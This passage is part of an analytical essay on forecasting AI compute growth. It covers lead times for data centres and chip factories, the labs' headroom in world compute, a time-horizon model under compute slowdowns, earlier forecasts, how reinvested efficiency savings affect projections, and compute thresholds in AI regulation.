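| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

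Epoch AI summarises this as one extra year for each tenfold increase in compute. Its example is OpenAI, whose compute stock was probably worth over $15 billion in 2025 and was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, the stock would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI puts the date at about 2035.

A delay of five years may look too large, since a trillion dollars is less than two tenfold steps away. The delays accumulate, however. Suppose that the first 2.2-fold expansion takes a year. An increase of that size is about a third of a tenfold step, so each later expansion takes about four months longer than the one before it:

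| Expansion | Time it takes | Compute stock afterwards | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | $33 billion | mid-2026 |
| 2 | 16 months | $73 billion | late 2027 |
| 3 | 20 months | $160 billion | mid-2029 |
| 4 | 24 months | $350 billion | mid-2031 |
| 5 | 28 months | $770 billion | late 2033 |

The stock then passes a trillion dollars in late 2034. Epoch AI also considers it plausible that a tenfold increase adds only four months, which would move the date to early 2032 by the same calculation.

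The slowdown has not happened so far. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Some lead times have also been shorter than the essay assumed. The essay's forecast for Meta's Hyperion data centre was late 2029 or 2030, but the dashboard now shows the site reaching 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

The model's weak point is its assumption that investors wait for one expansion to pay off before ordering the next. If a lab places a larger order every year without waiting, a three-year construction time delays the first chips by three years, but the lab's compute keeps growing at the old rate once deliveries begin. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments suggests that labs now order this way. The model would describe them much better after a bad year, when lenders wanted to see revenue before financing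 more.

Epoch AI applied the argument to a lab's total compute but exempted training runs for a year or two. A lab that spends a tenth of its R&D compute on final training runs can keep enlarging them for some time by moving chips from other work.

### When the leading labs run out of other people's chips

The headroom argument, which Epoch AI made in May 2026, concerns the chips that other users still have to give up. In its example, where OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples, their share after *t* years is

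20% × (4/3)^*t*

It doubles in 2.4 years. The assumption about the total makes a large difference, as one can see by replacing threefold growth with the 2.5-fold growth in new capacity that Epoch AI has measured since 2024:

| Years from the start | Share if the total triples each year | Share if it grows 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | impossible |
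| 5 | 84% | impossible |

The headroom lasts more than five years in one case and less than three and a half in the other. In practice it would run out earlier, because Google and Meta need chips for their own models and for advertising, and cloud companies have promised much of the rest to customers under long-term contracts.

After that, the labs could keep quadrupling their compute each year only if the whole industry's compute also quadrupled. Chips deliver about 50% more compute per dollar each year, so capital spending would have to rise 2.7-fold a year. From $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI begins to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Even if that doesn't happen, it doesn't expect progress to stop, since labs can keep training new models with the chips they have.

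The fourfold assumption matches You's estimate for Anthropic's spending, but OpenAI's plans imply some slowing. OpenAI forecasts data-centre capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold in both 2024 and 2025.

The headroom argument seems the safer of the two because it relies only on the fact that a share cannot exceed 100 per cent, not on a theory of how investors behave. It can show when the labs must stop growing faster than the industry, but not the industry growth rate they would then have to match.

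### Time horizons if compute slows

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how slower growth in compute would affect AI's abilities. It measures those abilities by METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the software tasks that an AI agent completes half of the time. This horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

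Let *Y* be the time horizon, *C* the compute used in training, *E* the compute used in experiments and *A* training efficiency. The model has two equations:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

The first makes the horizon depend only on effective compute. In the second, efficiency improves because labs run experiments, and a positive *β* means that proportional gains get harder to find as methods improve. The second leaves out researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that a shortage of compute limits research, so extra labour, human or AI, would not help. This assumption rules out the self-sustaining software progress that some economists think possible.

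Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to *E*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*. If *E* keeps growing at a steady rate, the growth of *A* adjusts until the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast. Efficiency then grows *λ*/*β* times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of R&D compute, the result is

growth of *Y* = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth of R&D compute

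where *γ* is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1 per cent. Since the horizon and OpenAI's R&D compute had both grown at constant rates, Whitfill and colleagues inferred that *γ* is constant too. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but share the same methods. On logarithmic scales, a common slope explained 91 per cent of the variation in time horizon that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. They don't treat the test as decisive, because it covered only two families and most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks.

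The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending to 2030, in which compute grows at roughly the old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. AI that completes month-long tasks half of the time would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay would be seven years.

Higher milestones suffer longer delays because more of the way to them lies in the slow period. If the growth rate falls to a fraction *f* of its old value when a milestone is *R* years away on the old trend, then

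delay = *R* × (1/*f* − 1)

With growth halved, a milestone one year away arrives a year late and one four years away arrives four years late.

Efficiency offers little relief in this model, because a slowdown in compute slows efficiency as well. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows fifteenfold. If the growth rate of compute halves on a log scale, compute grows 2.2-fold a year. Effective compute would then grow 6.7-fold if efficiency kept tripling, but only 3.9-fold if efficiency slowed in step. Including researchers' labour changes the result only modestly. In a rough calculation that did so, Whitfill and colleagues found that halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of the horizon by about 45 per cent.

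The assumption of constant growth has held up less well. Epoch AI finds that METR's time horizon began growing 40 per cent faster in October 2024, about when labs turned to reasoning models. That would shorten a seven-month doubling to five months. If R&D compute did not speed up by as much, the horizon isn't simply proportional to it, and a new method can lengthen the horizon without a matching increase in compute. The projected dates are therefore probably too late. The estimated delay depends on whether such jumps would continue with fewer chips for experiments. This is the same unsettled question about research to which the model assumes an answer.

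### How earlier forecasts have held up

Epoch AI's 2024 study of whether scaling could continue to 2030 examined power, chips, data and the delays in moving information between chips, and concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by then. To reach that size from GPT-6 Astra, the largest run would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year, which is twice the rate since Grok 4 but well below fivefold.

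The physical side of that forecast still looks sound. At 30 per cent utilisation, such a run would occupy about 87 million H100-equivalents for ninety days. If new capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the world will have about 310 million by the end of 2028. But the study estimated only what labs could do, and a lab with enough chips for such a run might prefer to use them for thousands of smaller experiments.

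In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Scharre (2024) projected that frontier training compute would reach about 1,000 times GPT-4's by the late 2020s or early 2030s, and effective compute about a million times. He initially assumed that training compute doubles every seven months, efficiency every eight to nine months and the cost of a training run every ten months. Because private companies could not pay for that growth in cost indefinitely, he lengthened the cost-doubling period by 1.5 months each year, an adjustment he called arbitrary.

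Scharre's starting rate has been fairly accurate. Doubling every seven months from GPT-4's release in March 2023 gives a training run with 64 times GPT-4's compute by September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra's is estimated at 47 times. Fivefold annual growth would have given 280 times. Scharre's rate would look less accurate if measured from an earlier, smaller model, because GPT-4 was far above the trend at the time.

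Scharre's forecast was less accurate for developers cut off from better chips. He expected them to reach frontier capabilities two to three years late, but Chinese labs have been only months behind. His calculation assumed that such developers could use the leaders' published methods, but not distillation or foreign chips.

Scharre estimated that a private company could spend at most tens of billions of dollars on one training run. No known run has come near that limit. GPT-6 Astra's run would have cost about $1.8 billion on H100s at $2 an hour. Companies have invested far more than tens of billions in compute as a whole, but Scharre's forecast covered only final training runs.

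### What reinvestment does to a projection

None of these models contains the number that decides whether efficiency eases the shortage, which is how much of the saved compute labs use again. Its effect is easy to see if everything else stays fixed. Take two labs that together hold 20 per cent of the world's compute and whose use would grow fourfold a year if efficiency never improved. Now let efficiency triple each year. The same work needs a third of the chips, and the labs save the other two thirds. If they reinvest a share *r* of the saving, their compute grows each year by a factor of

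4 × (⅓ + ⅔ × *r*)

The share *r* is the rebound. Here are the results after three years, if the world's total compute grows 2.5-fold a year:

| Share of savings reinvested | Yearly growth of compute | Physical compute | Effective compute | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3-fold | 2.4 times | 64 times | 3% |
| 50% | 2.7-fold | 19 times | 510 times | 24% |
| 100% | 4-fold | 64 times | 1,700 times | 82% |
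| 125% | 4.7-fold | 102 times | 2,700 times | impossible |

The labs' share of world compute shrinks if they reinvest less than 44 per cent of the savings and grows if they reinvest more. In the last row, the labs want more chips than exist, so chip prices would have to rise until some buyers dropped out. All four rows have the same efficiency gain and the same growth from other causes, but their physical compute differs by a factor of more than 40.

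The rows correspond to price elasticities of 0, 0.63, 1 and 1.14. Estimates for AI services fall on both sides of 1, so only the first row can yet be ruled out with much confidence. Faster efficiency gains would widen the range. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, labs that reinvested none of the gains would need 60 per cent fewer chips each year, despite the fourfold growth in everything else, while labs that reinvested all of them would still quadruple their compute.

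(The world total would not really stay on its path in every case. If the largest buyers wanted so few chips, TSMC would build fewer factories.)

### Laws that count operations

Forecasts of training compute matter to governments because several rules use training compute to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for models that may pose "systemic risks". California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, uses 10²⁶, as did President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force. Regulators can apply a compute threshold before a model exists, when they cannot yet test its abilities.

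The number of models that will exceed a given compute threshold depends on how fast training compute grows. xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The projection assumes that the largest training run's compute grows 4.6-fold a year and that other models are distributed below it in the same proportions as in the past. In an initial version, the projected runs together needed an unreasonable amount of electricity in 2030, so Epoch AI lowered its assumption about investment. More cautious assumptions gave 10 models for 2027, and more aggressive ones gave 80.

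Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 103 to 306 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 trained with more than 10²⁶. They also tested a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, which would cover 14 to 16 models a year. This keeps the regulator's workload constant, but it stops covering a model once someone trains one more than ten times larger, even though the older model is as dangerous as before.

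Anthropic's disclosure suggests that such forecasts may overestimate how many models exceed 10²⁶, and a regulator relying on outside estimates could make the same mistake.

Efficiency also erodes a fixed line from below, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) pointed out. Suppose that a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. The time until developers can reproduce it with 10²⁵ is

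ln 10 ÷ ln *A*

years, where *A* is the yearly gain in efficiency. That comes to 2.1 years if efficiency triples annually, one year if it rises tenfold, and ten months at the sixteenfold median that Aaron Scher found for catch-up. Lowering the threshold tenfold therefore buys a regulator perhaps one or two years.

Which compute to count has also become less clear. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that pretraining used to account for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, so adding up the stages gave a fair indication of a model's abilities. Labs now also use compute to generate synthetic data and to train larger models that they distil into smaller ones, and the rules often leave this out. A small model can therefore fall below a compute threshold even though the model it was distilled from far exceeded it.

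Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that US rules should cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review the criteria at least annually. Anthropic had described a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point when it supported SB 53. According to IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that the 10²⁶ threshold alone could exclude some capable models and had left an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face outside the rules. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

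David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is about a hundredth of the 10²⁷ FLOP used to train leading models and would burden smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). His figure for leading models fits GPT-6 Astra but not most of Anthropic's models, some of which advanced the frontier with less than a tenth as much compute. The June proposal's revenue or spending test would also exempt most small companies, however large their training runs. It would probably still cover a start-up such as Reflection AI, which has committed $1.8 billion a year to compute, so the objection has some merit for young companies with rich investors.

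Treaties that rely on finding large clusters of chips face a similar difficulty. backslashN pointed to Plan A, a proposal under which developers would publish their algorithms because inspectors would watch every cluster big enough to exploit them. If 10²⁵ FLOP became enough to train a dangerous model, about 4,300 H100s could do it in ninety days, and a cluster that size is much easier to hide than one of 43,000. Nesov replied that this depends on the ability in question. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP.

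Some proposals would set limits without counting operations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs set common limits on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Better pretraining methods would not weaken a limit on loss, because loss measures the result of pretraining rather than the compute used. But as Kaplan pointed out, loss doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning.

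### Four quantities to forecast

A forecast of "AI compute" is hard to check unless it keeps four quantities apart. Their recent growth rates differ widely:

| Quantity | Recent growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute in the largest final runs | 5-fold since 2020; 1.7-fold from Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra |
| R&D compute | 1.8-fold in dollars at OpenAI, 2024 to 2025 |
| Total compute | 4-fold in dollars at Anthropic, 3-fold at OpenAI; new capacity worldwide 2.5-fold |
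| Effective compute in the largest final runs | between 5-fold and 50-fold |

The low end of the range in the last row is the lower growth rate for final runs multiplied by a threefold efficiency gain, and the high end is the higher growth rate multiplied by a tenfold gain. After two years the range is about 26-fold to 2,500-fold, so a forecast of effective compute should always include the two rates used to calculate it.

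Total compute is the best place to start a forecast, because chip production limits it and companies report at least some of their spending. The forecaster then has to divide it between serving customers and R&D. Revenue helps estimate the customers' share. Anthropic has proposed that labs publish how they allocate compute, which would help estimate the R&D share if the figures separated final training runs from experiments. R&D compute is worth projecting separately even in a forecast of capability alone, because the experiments that use it are one source of later efficiency gains.

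The last allocation to project is the compute used for final training runs. Available R&D compute sets the upper limit, but labs decide how much of it to use. Multiplying the compute used in the final run by training efficiency gives effective compute. Using a lab's total compute instead would count chips that serve customers as if they were training the next model.
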